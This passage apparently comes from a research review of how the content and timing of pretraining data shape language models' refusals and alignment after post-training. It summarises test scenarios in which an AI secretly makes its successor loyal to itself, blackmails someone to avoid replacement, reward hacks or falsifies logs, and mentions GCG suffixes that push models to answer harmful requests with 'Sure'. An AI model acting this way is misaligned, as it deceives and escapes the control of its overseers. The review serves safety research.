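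Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, replaces 30% of updates throughout training with samples of the text that would otherwise arrive late. In the main experiments this lowered the loss on English, as expected, since the method added English updates. The results are more telling for small models that trained on English first and then only on code or mathematics. Early samples of code or mathematics hardly changed how well these models learned that material later, but they lowered the combined loss on that material and English. The models must therefore have kept more of their English, and greater exposure to English can't explain this because the samples had replaced English updates. This result resembles the two-weight model, where mixing the tasks led to a solution that served both.

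### When safety material begins

Lower loss on English or code is weak evidence of how a model will treat a harmful request. Sam and colleagues measured this directly in their 1.7-billion-parameter models. Their safety material came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which had used it from the start of training.

The safety material combined refusals of harmful requests with harmful web text that another language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts while explaining the danger. One version also added a special marker at random points in harmful text, so the model learned to predict the marker where content was unsafe. Three models received the safety material starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training, and until then trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. A fourth model trained on the filtered text throughout.

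Sam and colleagues generated answers with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most likely candidates. SafeBeam tracks ten possible continuations at once and drops the half in which the marker for unsafe content is most likely to come next. They tested the base models, then repeated the tests after instruction tuning that included some refusals, and again after one pass of benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also used a search algorithm, GCG, to find strings of characters that make a model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure".

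The best starting point differed by test:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues chart the attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, without printing the values. The axes run to 35% for the base models, 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after training on mathematics, so the instruction-tuned models differ by at most a few percentage points. The increase from 6% to 60% in the axis range suggests that a single pass through school mathematics undid much of the safety training in at least some models. Sam and colleagues found the clearest effect of timing after this mathematics training.

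Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received the safety material was the least safe, even though a filter had removed harmful text from its training data. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had never learned about harmful content complied more readily with harmful requests. Their result fits that explanation, but this model also saw no examples of refusal, so we can't tell whether it was less safe because it hadn't learned about harmful content or because it hadn't seen refusals.

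In their abstract, Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention generally makes models more robust and does not increase refusals of harmless requests. With SafeBeam, the first claim holds in three of the four tests, but under the GCG attack a delayed start worked better. With ordinary sampling, waiting until 20% or 60% usually worked better than starting at once. Confusingly, they at one point call a start at 60% "early". The second claim holds for ordinary sampling, where models with an early start were slightly more helpful with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, those models refused slightly more harmless requests, although the answers they did give were better.

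Models that started on safety material later also saw less of it. This matters especially for SafeBeam, which relies on the model's ability to predict the marker. A model that starts at 0% gets the most practice at that, so its advantage with SafeBeam may have nothing to do with timing. Under ordinary sampling, a delayed start gave better results. Sam and colleagues suggest that models benefit from learning general text first, though the amount of safety material could still be the reason.

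Small differences between starting points should also be interpreted with some caution. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from repeatedly sampling answers from each finished model, so they leave out the variation between pretraining seeds. Pretraining each variant took 32 high-end processors about a week, which makes repetition expensive. The evidence that never adding safety material is a disadvantage is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of a 20% start against a 60% start.

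Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' last-layer activations at the final token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked unsafe texts above safe ones. Without the marker, starting earlier made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate. With the marker, the effect was larger, and the model that started at 0% gave the best separation.

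This is weaker evidence for an early start than it appears. Predicting the marker requires a model to tell harmful text from harmless text, so the model that started earliest had the most training on something close to what the probe tests. Better separation also did not guarantee safer behavior, since the same starting point was not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can represent the difference clearly and still continue harmful text, because pretraining mostly rewards continuing the text.

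### Similar phases, different dispositions

There is also good evidence that language models develop in much the same way whatever their architecture, training data or size. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. Some were trained on the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

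For each checkpoint, they measured the probabilities the model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary English sentences, then tried to predict those probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. Every model went through the same phases. At first, predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of the preceding words rose, and finally both leveled off. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, and after the earliest steps they never explained less than half.

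Individual models also agreed closely. Michaelov and colleagues trained small models of all three architectures on the same text, with six seeds for each. They found that from step 80 onward, the correlation between the models' predictions was at least 0.93, even across architectures. They suggest that next-word prediction itself may produce these phases.

These results don't directly test deliberate ordering, because the models trained on shuffled text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* partly addresses this by comparing four orders. The researchers computed 14 summary measures of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that assigned the checkpoints to five states. At 14 million parameters, runs under all four orders passed through a shared sequence of states, but order affected how long they stayed in each one. However, the measures are summaries, such as the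 overall size of the weights, so two networks could match on them and still behave differently in particular situations.

Models can follow a shared course of development and still differ in the ways Sam and colleagues found, because average word prediction hardly depends on how a model responds to harmful requests. If two models gave identical log-probabilities to 999 of every 1,000 words and differed by three standard deviations on the remaining one, their predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.995. If that word were the first in a reply to a harmful request, one model might begin with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure", and the rest of each reply would tend to follow from there. The real correlations left more room for differences, since a correlation of 0.93 means that one model's predictions account for only about 86% of the variation in the other's.

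Michaelov and colleagues also excluded sentences that a classifier flagged as likely to be toxic. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary English, but it removed many of the contexts in which a tendency to refuse would appear.

Reordering a corpus doesn't change how often its words and phrases occur, and a model is constantly trained to predict the common ones, so runs with different data orders tend to reach similar average predictions. Refusals make up a small part of the text, and many settings of the weights can predict ordinary sentences equally well but handle harmful requests differently. Order can therefore have a larger effect on how a model handles those requests, as it did in the free directions of the linear model.

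The three simple quantities also explained the least variation in the largest models late in training, only a little over half. By then these models were beginning to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so Michaelov and colleagues infer that the larger models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues. A disposition such as refusing harmful requests would depend on cues of that kind, and the shared phases provide very little information about them.

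## Text about AI in pretraining and how much of its effect survives post-training

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. This writing could affect how a model behaves after developers train it to act as an AI assistant. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner gave the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" to the idea that text about badly behaved AI systems makes the models trained on it behave badly.

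Two experiments in early 2026 seem to disagree about how much training on text about AI changes a model's answers. Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI changed the answers of fairly small models, and that much of the change remained after post-training. OpenAI trained a more capable model on some of the same documents and found little consistent effect except on questions that closely resembled those documents.

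### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline model trained on the unfiltered text. For the filtered model, a keyword search removed documents that mentioned AI companies or famous evil computers, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers replaced it by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

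The other two models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in each stage, or 5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

Each of the 4,174 test questions describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned option always has some appeal, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. For each question based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as news stories, research papers and film synopses. The unmatched questions, which had no such documents, came from a textbook.

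The misaligned option in each question is easy to identify. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model's score therefore mostly reflects which answer it associates with an AI assistant, and is weaker evidence of what the model would do with real tools and opportunities.

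These are the percentages of misaligned choices. The post-training columns use the questions that had matching documents. "HHH" is the prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "You are an AI assistant" | Post-trained, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 41 | 34 |
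| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 27 | 21 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 12 | 9 |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI had made the baseline's answers worse. Ignorance of AI probably doesn't explain the drop, because a model that answered at random would score 50%. Adding 1% of good examples lowered the rate far more than filtering, which removed 9% of the corpus. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, and the filtered model saw almost no such documents.

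The type of document also mattered. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a friendly AI, to the midtraining of a filtered model. The 881 million tokens of stories had much less effect than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents. The researchers suggest that many of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, and that the scenario documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test.

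### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. SFT made two passes through 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, and DPO used about 270,000 pairs of answers. Roughly 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs were about safety.

In the base models, the aligned examples produced a gap of 36 percentage points from the baseline. After post-training, the gap was 22 points with no system prompt, 24 with the HHH prompt and 29 with "You are an AI assistant", the wording closest to the base-model test. Roughly three fifths to four fifths of the gap persisted.

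That is a lot, but the post-training included little that would change these particular answers. Its safety material mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text, while the test covers deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight rise in the aligned model's rate of misaligned answers, from 9% to 13%, to this mismatch. They also tested Olmo 3 7B, the Allen Institute's finished model of similar size, which was trained on none of these documents and chose the misaligned option 15% of the time. Olmo 3 differs in many other ways, including its pretraining data, but its score shows that a model can reach a nearly equally low rate without these documents.

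Post-training, however, removed most of the differences between the models on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The aligned examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. All four models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Benign fine-tuning left their answers roughly as they were after post-training.

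Oddly, the model trained on misaligned examples had the worst score of the four before post-training and the second best after it. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work which found that exposure to toxic text early in training made toxic behavior easier to train away later. On that account, a model that has seen many examples of misbehaving AI represents such behavior more distinctly, so post-training can target it more easily.

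This may be right, but the model's misalignment rate had already fallen substantially before post-training, over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though documents about misbehaving AI still made up the same proportion of the data. The researchers found no obvious mistake in the setup that would explain the drop. Chance could have played a part, especially as the models with added documents were trained on the rest of their data in a different random order from the baseline.

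### Early, late or throughout

To test timing, Tice and colleagues trained further models that received the synthetic documents only near the end. One version mixed them into midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. Another finished midtraining without them and then trained on an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. This extra stage made up the final 1%. The percentages of misaligned choices on the matched questions were:

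| Documents | When they appeared | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Aligned | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Aligned | Final 1% | 0.5 billion | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67 | 45 | 42 |
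| Misaligned | Final 1% | 0.5 billion | 74 | 46 | 43 |

In the base models, documents seen later in training had a larger effect, whether they were aligned or misaligned. After post-training, this still held for the misaligned documents, but the aligned ones worked best, or tied for best, when spread throughout training. Early exposure may make a disposition more durable, but the durability could equally come from the number of documents, which was eleven times higher when they were spread throughout training.

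The midtraining and final-1% versions used the same amount of synthetic text, so comparing them avoids that problem. With aligned documents and no system prompt, the final-1% version ended at 15% and the midtraining version at 24%. This looks like a recency effect, but the versions also differed in their concentration of synthetic documents and their learning-rate schedules. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text in midtraining and half of it in the final-1% version's extra stage, which had its own learning-rate cycle, rising and then falling to zero. With misaligned documents, the two versions ended with almost the same result.

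The ranking also changes with the prompt. Among models trained on filtered text, the final-1% version did better than the one trained throughout when there was no system prompt (12% against 16%) but worse with the HHH prompt (12% against 7%). Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. This holds for the unfiltered models with the HHH prompt, where midtraining alone achieved about 80% of the improvement, but without a system prompt it achieved only about half.

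Post-training lowered the misalignment rate by 10 points in the baseline and by 23 to 28 points in the three models trained on misaligned examples, regardless of when those examples appeared. This fits the idea that exposure makes the behavior easier to train away. The model trained on them throughout ended up better than the baseline because it started post-training only 6 points worse, whereas the models trained on them late started 22 and 29 points worse.

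In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Cho, Tice and colleagues tested order more directly, though over a much shorter stretch of training. They midtrained an existing base model of 120 billion parameters on synthetic documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. The researchers sorted 40 of these values into four groups, from core ethics to honesty, by how similar each value was to the rest. They trained some models on the groups in that order and others on an even mix. The order generally made either no difference or one that disappeared after further training. The researchers are cautious about this null result, which covers only one way of sorting the values.

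### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested whether the effect holds in a model closer to commercial ones. They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the published documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. Each set had about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in.

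Every version then went through the same reasoning post-training, with SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or amplified the documents' effects. The finished models scored about the same on general tests of science and programming.

On the two-option questions from the earlier study, the model trained on good examples did best, as expected, the one trained on bad examples did worst, and the one given no documents fell in between. All three chose the aligned option much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had, and the gaps between them were smaller, especially on the textbook questions. The post's introduction says these effects tend to disappear with reasoning post-training, but its detailed results still report a clear difference on these questions.

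Results were less consistent on seven chat tests. These included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and a scenario in which a model threatened with replacement could blackmail someone. On five of the tests, models trained on good examples scored about the same as those trained on bad examples. Models trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, while those trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

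On every chat test, the model was at least as aligned after training on either kind of document as it was without them. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of self-fulfilling misalignment, which predicts that bad examples should do harm. The OpenAI researchers suggest that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly. They add that familiarity with alignment failures might help a model learn better behavior during reinforcement learning, much as Tice and colleagues suggested for their odd result. They also raise the possibility that such documents make models better at recognizing tests, in which case a higher score need not mean better behavior elsewhere.

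The agentic tests, in which a model takes actions toward a goal, included chances to break rules in secret and coding problems that could not be solved honestly. The model trained on good examples did best on the tests of collusion between agents and falsifying logs, and worst on checking a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

This lack of difference may mean that the documents never affected behavior in these situations, or that they did and post-training removed the effect. Only the second would mean that the effect failed to persist. OpenAI leans toward the first explanation because the effect weakened as the tests became less similar to the documents, but it also reports that reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did.

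Cho and colleagues tested their models before and after SFT and found that some advantages from midtraining survived and others didn't. Straight after midtraining, models trained on the constitutional documents did better than a control when a user pushed back over two turns, when values conflicted, and on a test of whether they behaved differently when unmonitored. These advantages were gone after SFT. The advantage on blackmail persisted, at 18.5 points after midtraining, 18.7 after SFT, and 17.5 after benign fine-tuning, even though SFT made every model more likely to blackmail.

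### Why the two studies came out differently

The experiments differed in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion or 0.5 billion tokens | About 0.34 billion tokens |
| When it appeared | Throughout, midtraining or final 1% | After pretraining |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and reinforcement learning, no safety data |
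| Main tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chat and agentic tasks |

The last row accounts for much of the disagreement. On the one kind of test both groups used, both found an effect that survived post-training. Tice and colleagues had no agentic results to compare because their models weren't capable enough for such tests. OpenAI's negative results therefore limit how far the earlier finding extends but don't overturn it. The weak effect of the rewritten fiction supports the same conclusion.

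The gaps on the shared questions may be smaller partly because OpenAI's models rarely chose the misaligned option, which left less room for improvement. Model size alone seems a poor explanation, since the effect on blackmail lasted in a model with 120 billion parameters. Training on fewer tokens could have contributed, as OpenAI notes. But Tice and colleagues got persistent effects from half a billion tokens, and their checkpoints showed that most of the change came early in midtraining, so OpenAI's 340 million tokens is not obviously too few.

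OpenAI also suggests that earlier exposure might have lasted better. But Tice and colleagues' late versions received their documents at a similar stage and still kept much of the effect, so timing alone can't explain why the results differ. Neither study tested whether exposure throughout pretraining would survive reinforcement learning better than late exposure.

The type of post-training is harder to dismiss as a factor. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading runs. The researchers first midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing work fairly that never mentions cost. They then trained the models on assignments where the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, and tested them on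 assignments where the two pointed to different crews.

With SFT, the charter documents gave a 26-billion-parameter model a 34% advantage over a control in choosing the charter's crew. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the advantage was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheaper crew. When the model could reason in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. It often used phrases from the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, but still picked the cheaper crew.

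This makes reinforcement learning a plausible reason for OpenAI's weaker result, although it doesn't always erase the effects of earlier training. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), which found that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behavior in unfamiliar agentic tests, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Those documents explained principles, while the ones OpenAI used showed fictional AI systems making particular choices, and that difference could matter as much as the training method.

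### Does post-training matter far more?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had argued before either study that pretraining is a minor influence on a model's values. It had a stake in the matter, because critics had told the group that stories like its own might cause the misalignment they describe. (Tice and colleagues in fact based some of their test questions on *AI 2027*, including the one about designing a successor.)

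AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* relies mainly on the behavior of existing assistants. Claude acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from science fiction. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most writers on the web lack. The post also predicts that post-training will gain influence as developers devote a growing share of their computing power to it, but notes that nobody has shown that a training stage's share of computation equals its share of influence on values.

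The post also discusses a 2025 experiment in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on fake documents that described Claude as a frequent reward hacker, meaning it gets high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The model then did more reward hacking than one trained on documents with the opposite message. Reinforcement learning that taught only the format of answers left some of this tendency, but every kind of post-training that addressed behavior reduced it sharply. The AI Futures Project concludes that self-fulfilling misalignment does occur, but only when the documents are very salient and little later training addresses the problem.

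Tice and colleagues' results count against the first of these conditions. Their filtered model differed from the baseline only in lacking ordinary writing about AI, and it was still 4 to 10 points less misaligned after post-training, depending on the prompt. The results count less against the second condition, because the safety data targeted misuse and the experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the effects would hold up under training against deception or power-seeking. Olmo 3's good score would also be expected if other parts of a model's training can have the same effect.

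OpenAI's results support the general claim that post-training matters more, since reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on the chat and agentic tests. They give less support to the explanation from the AI Futures Project, which expects training on mathematics and coding to make models fixated on success and inclined to seek power. OpenAI's experiment used that kind of training, and alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. Longer training on agentic tasks might still have the effect the group predicts.

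A training stage's share of computation seems to be a poor guide to its influence. Post-training supplied less than 1% of the tokens in Tice and colleagues' models, yet it cut the rate of misaligned choices by about half in the model trained on bad examples throughout. In a later experiment with trading crews, Baines and colleagues midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then used SFT on 8,192 assignments that were ambiguous between the charter and profit. The model then chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. When 164 of those assignments, or 2%, instead favored the cheaper crew over the charter's, the figure fell to 13%. In a model midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of its SFT examples favored the charter.

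The documents' influence had already survived a round of general instruction tuning. It determined what the model did when the examples fit either of two motives, but it mostly gave way when a few examples favored one of them. Similarly, in the linear network that Anguita and colleagues analyzed, pretraining determined which of several equally good solutions fine-tuning would find. Anthropic's proposal for model spec midtraining relies on the same idea. Examples of good behavior often fit more than one principle, so the researchers first train the model on documents that explain the intended principle and the reasons for it.

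Documents can also fill gaps in post-training, but less reliably. Baines and colleagues taught models five of the charter's seven rules through unambiguous examples and the other two only through documents. With the documents, the largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, up from 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter model followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them. In a separate experiment with a made-up programming language, models used the rules left out of fine-tuning less and less as fine-tuning on the other rules continued. Most of these results come from single runs in simple, artificial settings, and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods.

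Geodesic Research, the organization behind Tice and colleagues' study, has since reached a similar conclusion. It now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when models face commercial-scale post-training, and it is moving from full pretraining to midtraining larger existing models. Its researchers are testing whether a good starting point can keep a model from learning bad behavior during reinforcement learning. Young describes one such project, in which researchers used documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that AI systems can misbehave in a specially marked mode but not outside it. This helped confine misaligned behavior to that mode.

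Baines and colleagues also found that a model's answers to questions can be a poor measure of what persists in its behavior. The model trained only on ambiguous assignments and the one that had seen 2% of profit-seeking examples knew the charter equally well. In conversation, both endorsed it and claimed to prefer rules over profit at about the same rate. Yet one chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and the other 13%. Tice and colleagues measured a lasting effect by having models choose between two described actions, so their result could overstate how much of the disposition would survive in a model that has to act.

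## Models that behave alike and then diverge under further training

Two models that give similar answers may respond very differently to further training. Two studies from 2026 found such hidden effects of earlier training in language models, but they seem to disagree about what produces them. Lu and colleagues found that safety text protected a model's refusals only when the text came at the very end of pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) found that models better retained what they learned in later training if some of the same data had been mixed into pretraining from the start.

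### Six branches of one model

Lu and colleagues started with a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B trained on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, or branches, and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. The sources were ordinary web text, web text chosen with a different quality filter, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and how AI should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those replies.

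All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. The SFT examples included refusals, so they taught the branches to refuse harmful requests. The DPO pairs rewarded helpfulness, and the branches lost some of this refusal behavior as a side effect.

Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion. If R is the percentage of a benchmark's prompts that a model refuses, then

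erosion = R(after SFT) − R(after DPO).

A branch's protection is the web branch's loss minus its own. On XSTest-unsafe, a set of 200 harmful requests, the web branch lost 51.9 percentage points and the safety branch lost 35.7, so the safety branch's protection was 16.2 points. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the web branch lost 11.7 points and the safety branch lost 8.4, so its protection was 3.3 points.

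A high refusal rate after DPO could simply reflect a high rate before it, so it is important to measure how far the rate fell. Averaged over three benchmarks, the web branch's refusal rate fell from 89.5% after SFT to about 57% after DPO, while the safety branch's fell from 88.2% to about 64%. The safety branch's final rate was about 7 points higher even though its initial rate was slightly lower.

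The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general knowledge after SFT. But differences in refusal across all six branches at that stage just reached statistical significance at the 5% level, and the safety branch was already slightly weaker on general tasks.

The refusal rate also counts a model that barely favors refusing a request the same as one that is almost certain to refuse, because Lu and colleagues had each model always pick the most likely next token. The safety text could have made the model favor refusing more strongly without making it refuse more often, and DPO would then have needed longer to reverse the refusals. The researchers checked a direction in the activations that earlier work had linked to refusal, but it did not cleanly separate the two branches. Comparing the probabilities that the models give to refusing would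 be a more direct test.

### What the text contained and when it came

Safety text was the only source that clearly protected refusals on all three benchmarks. The mathematical pages and the differently filtered web text gave no protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, but its average effect was close to zero. The safety branch was therefore probably not just memorizing refusal phrases.

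The synthetic educational text has no obvious connection to safety, but it gave strong protection on XSTest-unsafe, and after DPO the overall refusal rate of the branch trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety branch's. This weakens the claim that the protection depends on safety content. Extra training also helped a little regardless of the text, since a seventh model that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT lost more refusals than the web branch did.

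To test order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table gives the percentage points of refusal lost under DPO:

| Benchmark | No extra text | Web only | Safety only | Safety, then web | Web, then safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
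| XSTest-unsafe | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |

On average, the branch that ended on safety text lost 15 points less than the one that ended on web text. This is a recency effect, in that the safety text's protection disappeared when web text followed it.

Even when the safety text came first, it came after the model had already trained on 49 billion tokens, so both orders placed it in the last 2% of pretraining. The swap shows that 500 million tokens of web text can erase the protection from a block of safety text. It didn't test the effect of spreading the safety text across the first 49 billion tokens.

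The researchers repeated SFT, DPO and the tests with three seeds, but did not vary the seed for the extra pretraining. An accident in one branch's pretraining would therefore affect all three of its runs. A rebuilt safety branch reduces this worry. The safety text was only 219 million tokens long, so the original branch was trained on it more than twice, while the rebuilt branch was trained on it once. The rebuilt branch lost 7.9 points on AdvBench and 35.3 on XSTest-unsafe, close to the original's results.

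### Reinforcement learning, a second model and dose

The same divergence appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded the web and safety branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, both reached 40% accuracy, and refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. Because the branches matched in accuracy on both tasks, the safety branch's smaller losses were not due to learning less mathematics.

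The safety branch also changed as much as the web branch under DPO. In one pair of runs, DPO changed the weights in each layer by an average of about 0.17% of their size in both branches, and the activations drifted by similar amounts. These checks rule out the simplest explanation, that DPO hardly affects the safety branch, but they do not identify the correct one.

The result held in Pythia, a different model of about the same size, where the web branch lost 25.3 points on average and the safety branch lost 10.5. But the two branches already differed after SFT, when the safety branch refused 79.6% of harmful requests and the web branch refused 84.3%. The Pythia result is therefore better evidence for the durability of refusals than for a hidden difference between models that behave alike.

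The protection faded as the safety text became a smaller part of the model's history. Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens at later checkpoints:

| Tokens already seen | Safety text as a share of these | Average protection, points |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle result varied by 4.5 points between seeds, so the true effect could be zero. Later checkpoints also differ from early ones in more than the relative dose. The 4-trillion-token model still refused over 99% of AdvBench prompts after DPO, so there was almost no erosion to prevent. But when the researchers kept the early checkpoint and reduced the amount of safety text, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. Dose is therefore a good explanation for at least part of the fading.

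Safety text would have to total 40 billion tokens to make up 1% of a 4-trillion-token run, and 40 billion is more than 180 times what Lu and colleagues had. Midtraining can be that large, but few developers would use so much of it for safety text.

Training more directly on safe answers may require much less data. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained finished base models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 200 million tokens of harmful and harmless requests, reasoning and answers. They then ran GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, either with a mixture of safety and general prompts or with general prompts alone. Leaving out the safety prompts and rewards lowered safety by 13.2 points in the ordinary model but only 1.4 points in the midtrained one.

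This is good evidence that the effects of midtraining persist under reinforcement learning, but not of a latent imprint, because the midtrained models were already much safer before GRPO began. The comparison also varied the training material, not its order. Zhao and colleagues report that the same reasoning data worked far better as midtraining than as SFT, but both runs started from the same base model and trained on that data immediately, so the difference must come from the training settings.

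### The cost in refused harmless requests

In Lu and colleagues' model, the safety text preserved refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous as well as refusals of harmful ones, so it did not teach the model to tell the two apart more accurately. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of such harmless requests, the safety branch's protection was 13.5 points, larger than on any of the four sets of harmful requests in the same check. General ability was about 0.9 points lower. In Pythia, by contrast, the two branches refused nearly equal numbers of the harmless requests after DPO.

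The refusal counts for the two branches were reliable, since a separate classifier and the original search for phrases like "I cannot" agreed on 97% to 99% of answers. Despite the extra refusals, the classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. Tests of flattery and of broader values found no consistent difference either. The imprint made the model's tendency to refuse more durable without clearly making the model safer.

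### Mixing later data into pretraining

Feng and colleagues tested whether the way a model learns something affects how well it retains it. They first pretrained a model on general web text, with or without some target data mixed in, such as writing about music. They then trained it on the target data alone. Finally, they fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry, which made it forget some of what it had learned about music.

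They call the second stage post-training, although with music it looks more like midtraining than like the making of an assistant. They measured four losses, all on text held back from training:

| Measure | When | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | After the second stage | Target data |
| Retained loss | After the third stage | Target data |
| Fine-tuning loss | After the third stage | New material |
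| Retained pretraining loss | After the third stage | General web text |

The rise from immediate loss to retained loss measures how much the model forgot, much as refusal erosion does. Loss is a finer measure than refusal rate because it is based on probabilities.

The main experiments used models of 135 million parameters, pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. Feng and colleagues mixed varying amounts of a music dataset into pretraining, from none of it to one full pass. They then trained every model on the music until its held-out loss stopped improving. The immediate loss was nearly the same however much music the model had seen in pretraining. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, models that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower retained loss. This latent imprint appeared with music datasets of 30 million, 150 million and 300 million tokens.

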